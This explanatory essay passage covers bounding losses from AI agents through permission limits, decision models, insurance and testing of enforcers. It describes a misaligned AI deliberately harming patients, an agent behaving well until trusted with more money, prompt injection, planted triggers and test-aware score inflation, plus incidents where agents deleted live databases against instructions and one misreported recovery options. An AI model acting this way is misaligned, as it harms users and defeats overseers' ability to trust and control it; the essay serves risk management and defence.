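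Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that such restrictions would deny a superintelligence the detailed information about the whole world that it would need to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. A bound on losses requires restricting only what the machine can send or do, not what it reads. But a deployer who lets an agent run any program has to block some harmless programs or let some harmful ones run, because no checker can tell the two apart in every case.

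## What a tight bound costs in usefulness

A deployer can lower the worst-case loss bound to zero by switching the agent off, but then the agent does no work. Any other design accepts some possible loss for some benefit. Restricting the refund agent to ten templates lowered the weekend's bound to $44,800, but customers ask many questions that no template answers. Suppose 300 emails arrive each day. An agent that writes freely leaves 15 of them to staff, while one restricted to templates leaves 90. If each email costs $4 of staff time, the templates cost an extra 75 × $4 = $300 a day, or $109,500 a year.

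Researchers usually measure the loss of usefulness as the share of legitimate work that an enforcer blocks. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, placed a policy check between an agent and its computer's operating system. The success rate of attacks fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the check blocked 11.1% of legitimate actions. Better designs can block less legitimate work. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's tools apart, flagged 18.31% of legitimate tasks that needed two tools. The paper's own system, SEAgent, flagged none of them.

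Restrictions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. But a restriction can make an agent more useful overall. Claude Code needed far fewer permission prompts once it had a sandbox, and Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one that can change it.

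### A model of the trade-off

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang analyse this choice in the June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*. A designer has to decide who receives a risky medical treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient it helps, -1 for treating a patient it harms, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The designer knows what share of each group the treatment helps, but not which patients. An AI could identify them using further inputs, such as scans or genetic markers. The AI may be aligned or trying to do as much harm as possible, and the designer can't tell which.

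The designer can fix how many people in each group receive treatment, leaving the AI to choose which ones. The designer can also limit how informative the inputs are by setting the highest and lowest chance of success that any input may indicate. For each design, Fudenberg and Liang calculate a best case, with an aligned AI and inputs as useful as the limits allow, and a worst case, with a misaligned AI and inputs that suit its purpose.

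Suppose a treatment would help 60 of 100 patients and harm the other 40. If the designer ignores the AI and treats everyone, the net benefit is 60 − 40 = 20, or 0.2 per patient, whatever the AI's aims.

Now suppose the AI chooses 60 patients using unrestricted inputs. An aligned AI chooses the 60 whom the treatment helps, for a payoff of 0.6 per patient. A misaligned AI chooses all 40 whom the treatment harms and 20 whom it helps, so the payoff is (20 − 40) / 100 = −0.2. Fixing the number of patients treated already limits the loss, because an AI that could also choose the number could treat only the 40, for a payoff of −0.4.

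Finally, suppose no input may indicate more than an 80% chance of success, and the AI chooses 75 patients to treat. At best, the treatment would harm all 25 patients it leaves out. It then treats all 60 whom the treatment helps and 15 whom it harms, for a payoff of 0.45. At worst, the AI leaves out the 25 most likely to benefit, but because of the limit, only 20 of them would have benefited. It then treats 40 people successfully and harms 35, for a payoff of 0.05.

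Compared with treating everyone, unrestricted inputs add 0.4 to the best case and take 0.4 from the worst. With the 80% limit, the designer gains 0.25 and gives up only 0.15. In general, if treatment helps a share p of the group, with p above one half, and no input may indicate a chance of success above t, the AI should choose a share p / t of the patients. The formulas in the paper then reduce to

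best case = 2p − p / t

worst case = 4p − 2t − p / t

and each unit gained in the best case costs 2t − 1 units in the worst. For p = 0.6:

| Highest chance of success an input may indicate | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Worst-case cost per unit of best-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no limit) | 60% | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 67% | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
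| 70% | 86% | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 60% (inputs reveal nothing) | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | No gain |

A limit on totals alone can't improve this trade-off. Suppose the hospital's ceiling rules out any net harm, so the worst case must be at least zero. With unrestricted inputs, the hospital would have to treat 80 of the 100 patients, and the best case would be 0.40. If it also limits the inputs to a chance of success of about 84%, it can treat 71 patients, and the best case rises to 0.49.

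### Which inputs to limit, and where to rely on the AI

The limit in this example applies only to evidence that treatment will help. Inputs may still show conclusively that treatment will harm. When treatment usually helps, an aligned AI is useful mainly for finding the exceptions, and for that it needs evidence of harm. Conclusive evidence of benefit is less useful, and a misaligned AI can use it to deny treatment to the people who need it.

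In groups that treatment usually harms, the designer should do the reverse. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of a group in which treatment helps four patients in nine. They let the AI choose one sixth of the group to treat, and they restrict its inputs so that none indicates a chance of success below one in three. The best case is then 1/6. The worst is −1/18, because even the AI's most harmful choice helps a third of the people it treats.

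In the model, when gains and losses are equal, the designer should begin relying on the AI for groups whose success rate is closest to 50%, where the right decision is least certain. In the paper's example, treatment helps 44% of patients aged 18–39, 70% of those aged 40–75 and 10% of older patients. A designer who becomes more worried about misalignment should withdraw the AI from the oldest group first and from the youngest last. For the oldest group, the designer can't guarantee a success rate above 10% among the people the AI chooses, so input limits give little protection.

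A fixed rule already handles easy cases well, yet many firms would give those cases to an AI and keep the doubtful ones for staff. If 98% of claims for parcels lost in the post are genuine, the refund shop can pay them all automatically, and an AI could add little by looking for the other 2%. This reasoning assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If a wrong treatment does three times as much harm as a right one does good, treatment is worthwhile only above a 75% chance of success, and the uncertain groups are the ones near 75%.

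### Weighing the best case against the worst

To choose a row from the table, Fudenberg and Liang use a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for decisions where the evidence is too thin to support probabilities. It gives each option a score:

score = η × worst case + (1 − η) × best case

The weight η, between 0 and 1, measures how cautious the designer is. For the group in which treatment helps 60%, a designer with η below 0.3 should leave the inputs unrestricted, and one with η above 0.83 should ignore the AI. The 80% limit is best when η is about 0.47. If the designer couldn't limit the inputs, the AI would be worth using only when η is below 0.5.

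The rule ignores every payoff between the worst and the best. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) shows how this follows from conditions that look harmless. One is that combining two possibilities with the same payoff shouldn't change how options rank. Suppose an agent's payoff will be −0.2, x or 0.6. If x is −0.2, combining the equal payoffs leaves −0.2 and 0.6. If x is 0.6, combining them leaves the same pair, so the two agents rank equally. An agent with x in between is at least as good as the first and no better than the second, so it must rank equally too. If a designer has evidence about the middle outcomes, the rule would ignore it.

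A loss ceiling can rule out a design that a weight on the worst case would accept. Suppose a design could earn a firm $1 million at best and lose it $5 million at worst. With η = 0.1, its score under Hurwicz's rule is 0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $5 million, or $400,000, so it ranks above doing nothing. A firm with only $2 million to lose should still reject it. The ceiling removes such designs first, and the firm can then compare the rest by expected value, Hurwicz's rule or any other method.

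### Where real agents break the assumptions

The model needs reliable success rates for each group. A hospital may have them from earlier trials, and the refund shop can estimate how many claims of each kind are genuine. But an attacker can change the shop's figures by sending a thousand false claims, and a general-purpose agent often takes on tasks that nobody has figures for.

The designer must also be able to check the totals. This is easy for refunds, because the enforcer counts them. It is much harder for an agent that writes software, because the number of changes it makes is a poor measure of how many are harmful.

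Payoffs in the model stay between −1 and 1 per patient, but the loss from an email sent by the refund agent has no such limit. If the worst case is minus infinity, the score under Hurwicz's rule is minus infinity for any weight η above zero, so even a slightly cautious designer would have to ban the emails.

Input limits raise a further difficulty because the designer must know that no input indicates more than, say, an 80% chance of success, and a capable AI may find patterns that nobody has noticed. Fudenberg and Liang suggest banning certain inputs, making them coarser or altering them as privacy software does, but they leave open how to work out the limit for a real set of inputs. Until someone does, a worst-case bound that relies on the limit is less secure than one that relies only on the number of people treated.

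The model also assumes a single decision by an AI that is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile. In practice, a designer could start with small decisions and learn from the results. But a misaligned agent might behave well until it controlled more money, so a good record with $200 refunds would be weak evidence that it would handle $20,000 refunds well.

### The objection that worst cases are too pessimistic

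In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi criticised maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, under maximin the New Yorker should take the dull job, however small the risk. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a similar objection in a CNN essay, *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010). He wrote that worst-case thinking treats the worst outcome as if it were certain and replaces risk analysis with speculation.

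The objection is strong for the refund shop, where the templates cost $109,500 a year. If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over the agent each year, the templates save money on average only if a takeover would cost about $11 million more with free text than with templates. An owner who cared only about average cost, and doubted that a small shop's emails could do that much damage, would let the agent write freely.

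*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows how evidence about alignment could enter the decision to delegate, by comparing the expected value of delegating a choice with that of making it oneself. People use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's skill is worth more than the conflict of interest costs. The paper proves that trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds can be rational even when the agent's values differ considerably from the user's. In this framework, an agent's access to more options can be a reason to delegate to it, whereas extra permissions can only raise a worst-case bound or leave it unchanged.

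*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) uses a weight similar to Hurwicz's but defines it as the probability that an AI adviser is aligned. In their model, an aligned adviser reports honestly and a misaligned one may say anything. The best policy is to take moderate reports at face value and treat extreme ones as less extreme. A doctor whose trusted range ended at 80%, for example, would treat a report of 99% as 80%. On a true-or-false question, the advice has no guaranteed value unless the probability of alignment exceeds one half. With many possible answers, the threshold can be much lower, in some cases one divided by the number of answers. Evidence that raises the probability of alignment from 40% to 70% can therefore change what the user should do.

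### The reply, and where it fails

A loss ceiling rules out options whose worst-case loss the deployer can't accept. The deployer then chooses among the rest by expected value, taking evidence about alignment into account. Under maximin, the deployer would instead have to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the refund shop's ceiling is $50,000. Raising the daily refund cap from $5,000 to $6,000 would add $4,000 over four calendar days, bringing the bound to $48,800. The shop could afford that, but whether the increase is worthwhile depends partly on how rarely the agent makes mistakes. The same evidence helps the shop choose between two models, since models with the same permissions have the same bound.

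This reply works well for refunds but fails for free text, where the possible loss has no finite limit. A company that lets an agent write to the public has to justify this with probabilities, including the probability that the model behaves well. Developers already make this kind of choice for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes replacing permission prompts on most plans with a classifier, which lowers the expected loss but not the worst-case loss. A deployer who relies on a classifier should say so instead of quoting a bound that covers only the refunds.

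The reply also tends to overlook the harm that happens without the agent. In the treatment example, ignoring the AI and treating everyone still harms 40 patients in 100. At the refund shop, the alternative to the agent is a clerk, who also writes freely and might be deceived or bribed by a criminal. If the shop accepts that risk from a clerk, it can't reject the agent merely because the possible loss from its emails has no finite bound. It needs another reason. For example, one malicious email could take over 40 copies of the agent at once but would probably not fool 40 clerks.

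A deployer also can't entirely ignore evidence about alignment when setting the loss ceiling. People reasonably accept a larger possible loss when they have good reason to think it very unlikely, which is why Harsanyi's New Yorker should take the flight. Decades of airline accident records support that judgement. The prompt injection results that Anthropic reports can't justify a higher ceiling in the same way for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

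## Insurance, escrow and collateral

A deployer may accept a possible loss because it is below the ceiling or because no finite bound exists. Either way, the deployer still has to decide who would pay for it. An insurance policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay. A liability cap, usually a contract clause, is the most the deployer will owe. Neither figure reduces the damage, so neither is a worst-case loss bound, though both are easy to mistake for one.

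Suppose a firm's agent deletes data, costing the firm's customers $20 million. The firm has a $5 million insurance policy with no deductible.

| Firm's own assets | Liability cap in its contracts | Insurer pays | Firm pays | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | None | $5m | $15m | $0 |
| $3m | None | $5m | $3m | $12m |
| $3m | $1m | $1m | $0 | $19m |

The loss is $20 million in every row. In the second row, the firm goes bankrupt and its customers bear most of the damage. In the third row, the customers bear even more, because the insurer pays only what the firm owes. An enforcer that stopped the agent from deleting more than $5 million worth of data would reduce the loss itself to $5 million.

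Insurance can still justify a higher loss bound if the bound counts only the firm's own losses. A firm that can afford to lose $3 million might accept a bound of $8 million if it has a $5 million policy. This works only if the policy pays when an attacker has taken over the agent, because the bound assumes the agent is compromised.

### Escrow and collateral for a single task

In escrow, a third party holds a payment until the agreed conditions are met. Collateral is a deposit that one side forfeits if it fails to perform. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of payment rules released in April 2026. The rules cover a user, a provider that runs an agent, and an underwriter that takes on risk for a premium.

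For some tasks, such as making slides, the user risks only the fee. The user puts the fee in escrow, and the provider receives it once an evaluator has approved the work. Because the agent never holds the money, escrow limits what the user can lose in fees, but it doesn't limit any other harm. Hua and colleagues put tax filing in this group, although they note that a wrong return can lead to penalties and audits, so a user could get a $200 fee back and still owe the tax office $10,000.

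Other tasks require the user to hand over money before anyone can check the result. In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The $2 fee goes into escrow as before. For the $10, the underwriter charges a $0.20 premium and asks the provider to deposit $1 as collateral. The payment system releases the $10 only after the premium is paid and the collateral is deposited. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, the provider may lose the deposit, and the underwriter repays the user up to the policy limit. If the provider refuses to deposit anything, the user can go ahead only by signing a statement that accepts the whole risk.

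In their simulation, Hua and colleagues set the two amounts as follows:

collateral = M / (1 + e^(−s(p − m)))

premium = p × (M − collateral) × (1 + λ)

M is the money handed over and p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. The collateral is half of M when p equals m, and s sets how steeply it rises around that point. The markup λ pays for the underwriter's costs, capital and profit. With M = $1,000, m = 20%, s = 10 and no markup, the formulas give:

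| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $182 | $41 |
| 20% | $500 | $100 |
| 35% | $818 | $64 |
| 50% | $953 | $24 |

The premium falls at high levels of risk because the provider's deposit covers nearly everything, so a low premium doesn't mean that an agent is safe. The premium and the deposit are both proportional to M, the amount of money the user hands over, so halving M halves both.

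The simulation ran 5,000 jobs with an average failure chance of 15%. Users bought cover when the premium was lower than the loss they expected, and providers became less willing to deposit collateral as the amount rose. When the underwriter estimated every risk perfectly and added no markup, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%. With a markup of 100%, they bought cover for 13% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. The collateral requirement also prevented some risky jobs, which cut the number of failures by 12–23%.

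With no markup, the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt, while any markup of 10% or more kept it solvent. But an underwriter that mistook every failing job for a safe one charged very little, attracted 82% of users and ended up $67,483 in debt. The simulation overstates those users' protection because it counts them as fully repaid, even though a bankrupt underwriter can't pay. It also assumes that jobs fail independently, so it leaves out an attacker who takes over many agents at once.

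### Pricing an agent from its log

An underwriter needs some way to estimate p. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose calculating it from the agent's trace, the log of its actions. Their method has five steps:

1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying.
2. It scores the action for blast radius, uncertainty, timing and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm. It then multiplies the weighted total by a score for irreversibility, so an action that only reads a file scores zero.
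3. It combines the scores into one number for the whole run, R = 0.6 × the average score + 0.4 × the average of the riskiest fifth.
4. It converts R into a probability of failure, p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)). An insurer would adjust the two constants for each type of work.
5. It works out the expected claim:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

S is the loss if the agent fails, D is the deductible the customer pays first, and C is the policy limit. The customer also bears a share ρ of the remaining loss. The factor v, between 0 and 1, lowers the figure when the log is weak evidence that the agent was responsible.

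In one of the paper's cases, a coding agent repairs a date format and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. Editing the code scores 0.081, and the update, which overwrites live records without a trial run, scores 0.621. These give a combined score of R = 0.29 and a loss probability of p = 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and an extra charge for very bad outcomes brings the premium to $12,324.

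A premium of 42% of the amount at stake is hardly worth paying. An engineer's review costs $80 in the study, so the company should have an engineer check the update first. The premium also depends on details of the scoring. Xu and colleagues used only the riskiest action in the second part of step 3. Averaging the riskiest fifth, here two actions, would lower p to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

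Xu and colleagues compared trace-based pricing with charging every customer the same price. On average over 25,000 simulated runs, the flat price differed from the expected loss by $17,700 and the trace-based price by $569. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000–20,000 per run, while some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000. The overcharged customers would tend to leave, which would raise the price for everyone else.

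The simulation partly guarantees this accuracy, because Xu and colleagues generated its traces from the same failure probabilities that the method had to estimate. The method did less well on 5,000 real logs from coding agents, where it gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

On 1,000 real coding logs, the average loss in the worst 5% of runs fell by 72%, to $3,069. The reduction came from intervening before risky actions, for example with a human review, whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. Better pricing did not contribute, because a premium only determines who pays for a loss. The interventions interrupted 18.8% of runs. Under a simpler rule of intervening at every deletion, database change or payment, 25.7% of runs were interrupted and this average loss was $5,018.

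The logs were real, but Xu and colleagues used fixed rules to set the dollar loss for each run and the amount a review was assumed to prevent, because insurers don't yet have a record of settled claims for AI agents. An expert checked 300 of the labels and accepted 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the reasoning behind the labels but not the dollar amounts.

### Which agents an insurer can price

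Xu and colleagues argue that only agents with a defined role are insurable. Such an agent, like the refund agent, does one category of task with limited permissions and has a history of comparable runs. Their theorem concerns how many past runs an insurer needs before trace-based prices are reliably better than a flat price. The number grows with the number of features the insurer has to track in each trace. A fixed set of tools and a maximum length keep that number finite. A general-purpose assistant that can run any program has no such limits, so it would not qualify.

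The theorem is about accurate pricing, so it supports a narrower conclusion than "insurable" suggests. An insurer could still sell cover for a general-purpose agent at a cautious price, because a $1 million policy limit caps the insurer's loss even if the damage has no bound. The theorem also assumes that runs are independent and resemble past ones, and an attacker can break both assumptions.

Xu and colleagues deal with attackers mainly through contract terms. They would exclude harm from prompt injection unless the customer had carried out specified input checks and the provider had accepted the remaining risk by contract. A deployer whose policy has that exclusion could be uninsured in the case that sets its worst-case bound.

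### Claims that arrive together

Insurers rely on pooling many customers' claims. As with the 40 copies of the refund agent, pooling does little against a common-cause failure, such as a faulty update to a model that all the customers use. Let q be the chance of a shared failure during the year, μ₁ the average claim per customer if it happens, and μ₀ the average claim if it doesn't. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

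q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The number of customers doesn't appear in this expression, so adding more of them can't remove the remaining risk. Xu and colleagues illustrate a shared failure with q = 1% and μ₁ = $50,000. Suppose also that μ₀ is $100. The expected claim is then 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $599 per customer, and the standard deviation of the average claim can't fall below about $5,000. An insurer that charges $700 would make money in most years:

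| Customers | Premiums collected | Claims in an ordinary year | Claims after a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.7m | $0.1m | $50m |
| 10,000 | $7m | $1m | $500m |
| 100,000 | $70m | $10m | $5bn |

Whatever an insurer's size, a shared failure costs it about 71 years of premiums. Xu and colleagues prove that if an insurer's assets per customer stay at least a fixed amount below μ₁, its chance of ruin is at least about q, however many customers it signs up.

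The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a US think tank, argues that cyber insurers can't protect themselves from many claims arriving at once by spreading their customers across regions, industries and company sizes. A property insurer with customers in both Ohio and Florida, by contrast, knows that one hurricane won't hit all of them. Claims could also arrive together without a technical failure. A study of AI insurance by the research organisation RAND, described by Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings*, includes the risk of a "legal shock", a court ruling or enforcement action that exposes many companies to claims over a common practice.

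An insurer can limit its loss with an aggregate cap. If each policy pays at most $5 million a year and the insurer sells no more than 100 policies to firms that use the same model, the insurer can't pay more than $500 million for a failure of that model. To apply the cap, the insurer has to know which model each customer's software uses, including software from suppliers. Firms that the insurer turns away to stay under the cap remain uninsured.

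### Reinsurers and governments

Insurers can buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. A reinsurer can balance a shared AI failure against unrelated risks such as earthquakes, but its losses can still add up if many of the insurers it covers have customers who depend on one model. Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the industry, who lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers, an online publication, describes these bonds as a possible backstop for extreme AI losses, but says that investors, like insurers, usually need data on past events to judge the risk.

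Higher premiums alone don't solve the problem either. In another simulation by Xu and colleagues, the year's premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 1.7% of cases under a formula modelled on the Agentic Risk Standard. Adding a charge for extreme losses raised this to 23.8%, and a larger charge raised it to 79.8%, but fewer customers then bought cover. The simulated insurer had no outside capital or reinsurance. Xu and colleagues conclude that private insurers can handle ordinary failures with limited, verifiable claims, while shared failures need policy limits, reinsurance, compulsory pools or public money.

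*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes a layered US federal backstop similar to the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under that act, a nuclear plant's operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage. The act also caps the operators' total liability, so if damages exceeded the cap, victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

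The other model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares insurers' losses from large attacks. FDD (2026) considers it only a partial model for cyber risk, because Congress designed it to restore terrorism cover that insurers had excluded. As with rocket launches, a government backstop moves part of the loss to taxpayers without reducing it.

### The market in late 2026

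Most cyber policies are written for security events such as break-ins, but an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are revising their wording, mostly to clarify how existing cover applies when AI is involved. QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some in the industry are discussing exclusions for failures that hit many organisations at once. Some insurers may also treat a costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent worked as designed.

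RAND's researchers read insurers' filings with US regulators and found that most of the market had taken no position. Hinton describes three groups:

- Some insurers exclude AI. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI in January 2026. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use ISO forms, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions. Berkley filed a much broader one that covers the use, development and deployment of AI.
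- Some insurers cover particular AI losses. Munich Re insures against poor model performance, false output and privacy violations, among other things. Coalition covers certain security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes.
- Most policies neither include nor exclude AI, so a customer may find out whether it is covered only by making a claim.

A firm with several policies can still have gaps in its coverage. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers are narrowing cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies separately, which may leave no single policy that covers an AI loss in full. A report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM describes a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output and an outage at an AI provider. Each would involve different policies, but the report doesn't specify which, according to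 *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026).

The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several kinds of liability policy already cover AI without mentioning it, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. They may be right in the long run, but for now insurers can remove unstated cover when a policy is renewed, and Verisk's standard wording makes that easy.

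Specialist insurers such as Armilla and AIUC sell stand-alone AI policies. FinTech Global's *Klaimee lands $5.5m to insure autonomous AI agents* reports on a start-up that offers insured performance warranties. A market guide, Agent Insured's *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026), counted at least twelve insurers or programmes in April, with modest limits per risk that included $9.25 million at Testudo and $25 million at another insurer. The refund shop's $44,800 bound with templates is well below both limits. With 40 free-writing copies and no shared cap, refunds and leaked records alone could cost $16.8 million, which exceeds Testudo's limit.

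### Do premiums reward a tighter bound?

Insurers have reasons to reward a deployer that bounds its agent's losses. A LawAI blog post by someone who works at AIUC argues that an insurer with safer customers can charge less, win business and pay fewer claims. Car insurers, for example, track how their customers drive. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that cyber insurers ask applicants about their safeguards and charge less if these are good. Fortune (2025) describes AIUC's plan to combine insurance with audits and certification of agents. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, builds an underwriting framework around an agent's autonomy and delegated authority, both of which a deployer can restrict.

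But insurers that offer a discount for cyber safeguards may not offer one for limiting an agent. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. The article is based on an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so she has an interest in showing that existing methods fall short. The finding is still plausible, because a strong password policy doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own access. Insurers also have few past claims to estimate from when working out what a spending cap is worth to them.

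Even a well-informed insurer may have no reason to reward a tighter bound. Suppose a policy has a $5 million limit and an attacker has a 0.2% chance per year of taking over the insured agent. An attacker who succeeds always causes the largest possible loss.

| Worst-case loss | Insurer pays | Expected claim per year | Loss above the policy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $5m | $10,000 | $45m |
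| $10m | $5m | $10,000 | $5m |
| $5m | $5m | $10,000 | $0 |
| $1m | $1m | $2,000 | $0 |

If a policy's limit is $10 million or less, reducing the worst case from $50 million to $10 million would prevent up to $40 million of damage but save the insurer nothing. The insurer has a reason to lower the premium only once the worst case is below the limit. A liability cap also weakens the deployer's own incentive to reduce losses. If its contracts cap what it owes customers at $1 million, reducing their possible loss from $20 million to $2 million wouldn't lower the damages it has to pay.

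Xu and colleagues tested whether controls make agents easier to insure. When capital to cover extreme losses was expensive, choosing the best control for each simulated run raised the share of runs worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5%. On real coding logs, the share rose only from 83.6% to 83.9%.

Insurers can also encourage tighter bounds by making limits a condition of cover. Xu and colleagues suggest requiring customers to disclose an agent's autonomy, transaction limits and access to live systems, and requiring a new assessment after a major model upgrade. If the refund shop's policy required a $5,000 daily cap and the shop raised it for a holiday sale without telling the insurer, the shop could face a larger possible loss with no cover.

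## Testing the bound and arguing for it

An insurer that makes a $5,000 daily cap a condition of cover will want evidence that the cap works, and so should the shop. The most direct test is to replace the model with a tester, either a person or a script, that has every credential and connection the agent's software holds and tries to exceed each limit. The model is replaced because it might refuse to attack its own deployer or fail to generate the attack, while a script runs whatever attack its author writes.

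For the refund agent with ten templates, the tests could look like this:

| Limit | What the tester tries | Result the bound requires |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per refund | Refunding an order worth $201, then one worth 200 British pounds | The enforcer refuses both |
| $5,000 per calendar day | 26 refunds of $200 in one day | The enforcer pays 25 |
| The same cap under load | 40 simultaneous requests for $200 when the day's total is $4,800 | The enforcer pays one |
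| Ten templates | An eleventh message, then a forbidden pair of templates | The eleventh message and the second half of the pair never go out |
| No other route | Contacting the payment company, the mail server and an outside website directly | Every attempt fails |
| Failing closed | Requesting a refund with the enforcer switched off, then restarting it | No payment while it is off, and the day's earlier refunds still count afterwards |

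The tester should use the live payment system, because a test copy may have different settings, and send the refunds to an account the shop owns. OpenAI advises companies to keep enough evidence to show both what somebody attempted and what happened. For the shop, this means comparing the enforcer's log with the bank statement.

A single failed test disproves a cap, but a passed test is much weaker evidence that the cap holds, especially for faults that depend on timing. If 30 rounds of simultaneous requests produce no overspending, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% per round, at 95% confidence. So someone also has to read the code and confirm that it checks the total and reserves the money in one step. Even a machine-checked proof may not rule out timing faults. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes such a proof for an agent's enforcer and notes that its formal model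 doesn't cover concurrency or timing.

### Timing a real shutdown

To measure the halting time, the shop has to stage an incident at the worst hour without warning the staff who will respond. The halting time runs from the first harmful action until every credential has stopped working and no queued jobs remain.

Suppose the tester starts at 6 p.m. on the Friday of a holiday weekend, and nobody looks at the refunds until 8 a.m. on Tuesday. The halting time is at least 86 hours instead of the assumed 72, and the incident touches five calendar days. Refunds could reach $25,000, wrongly chosen templates $15,000 and leaked fragments $16,200. The total of $56,200 is above the shop's $50,000 ceiling. The shop could have the enforcer stop all payments and emails after 48 hours unless an employee has reviewed the log, but this would help only if the employee reads it.

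OpenAI recommends such drills before a company gives its agents broad autonomy, and suggests rehearsing for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

The shop has to repeat the tests whenever the agent gains a tool or a permission, and whenever a supplier updates a connection. Adding a fourth tool means testing that tool alone and paired with each of the other three. A more capable model may be better at breaking the enforcer, so the shop also needs to re-examine the evidence that the enforcer holds after every change of model.

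### Why good behaviour is no evidence

Suppose the agent has paid 100,000 refunds and never asked for more than $200. The enforcer has never had to refuse a request, so the record doesn't show whether it would. B(P) is a maximum over every policy the permissions allow, but a record of good behaviour covers only the policy the agent followed.

The record is also weaker evidence about the agent itself than it looks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A developer could also have planted a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. Großmann cites a proof that no finite set of observations can generally certify how a system will behave when its possible inputs are unlimited. He also cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions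 of safety evaluations refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can inflate scores.

Bad behaviour, however, can disprove the cap, and one refund of $201 would be enough. A good record is still useful for estimating expected loss, as long as conditions stay the same.

### Incidents compared with a list

An analyst can also check the bound against real incidents by asking whether a list of the agent's access, made the day before each incident, would have covered what happened.

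In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. The lasting loss was mostly time. Because the agent could write to the live database, a complete list of the damage it could do would have included deleting it. Lemkin's instruction did not count as a limit, because nothing outside the agent enforced it.

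The loss at PocketOS, a software company, was worse. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production databases in nine seconds in April 2026. The deletion also erased the backups, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used an access token with too many permissions. Its deletion of the databases would have appeared on a list of everything the token allowed, but not on a list of the agent's intended tasks. No plausible halting time would have helped, since nobody can react in nine seconds. Only a token with fewer permissions or a backup out of the agent's reach would have lowered the bound.

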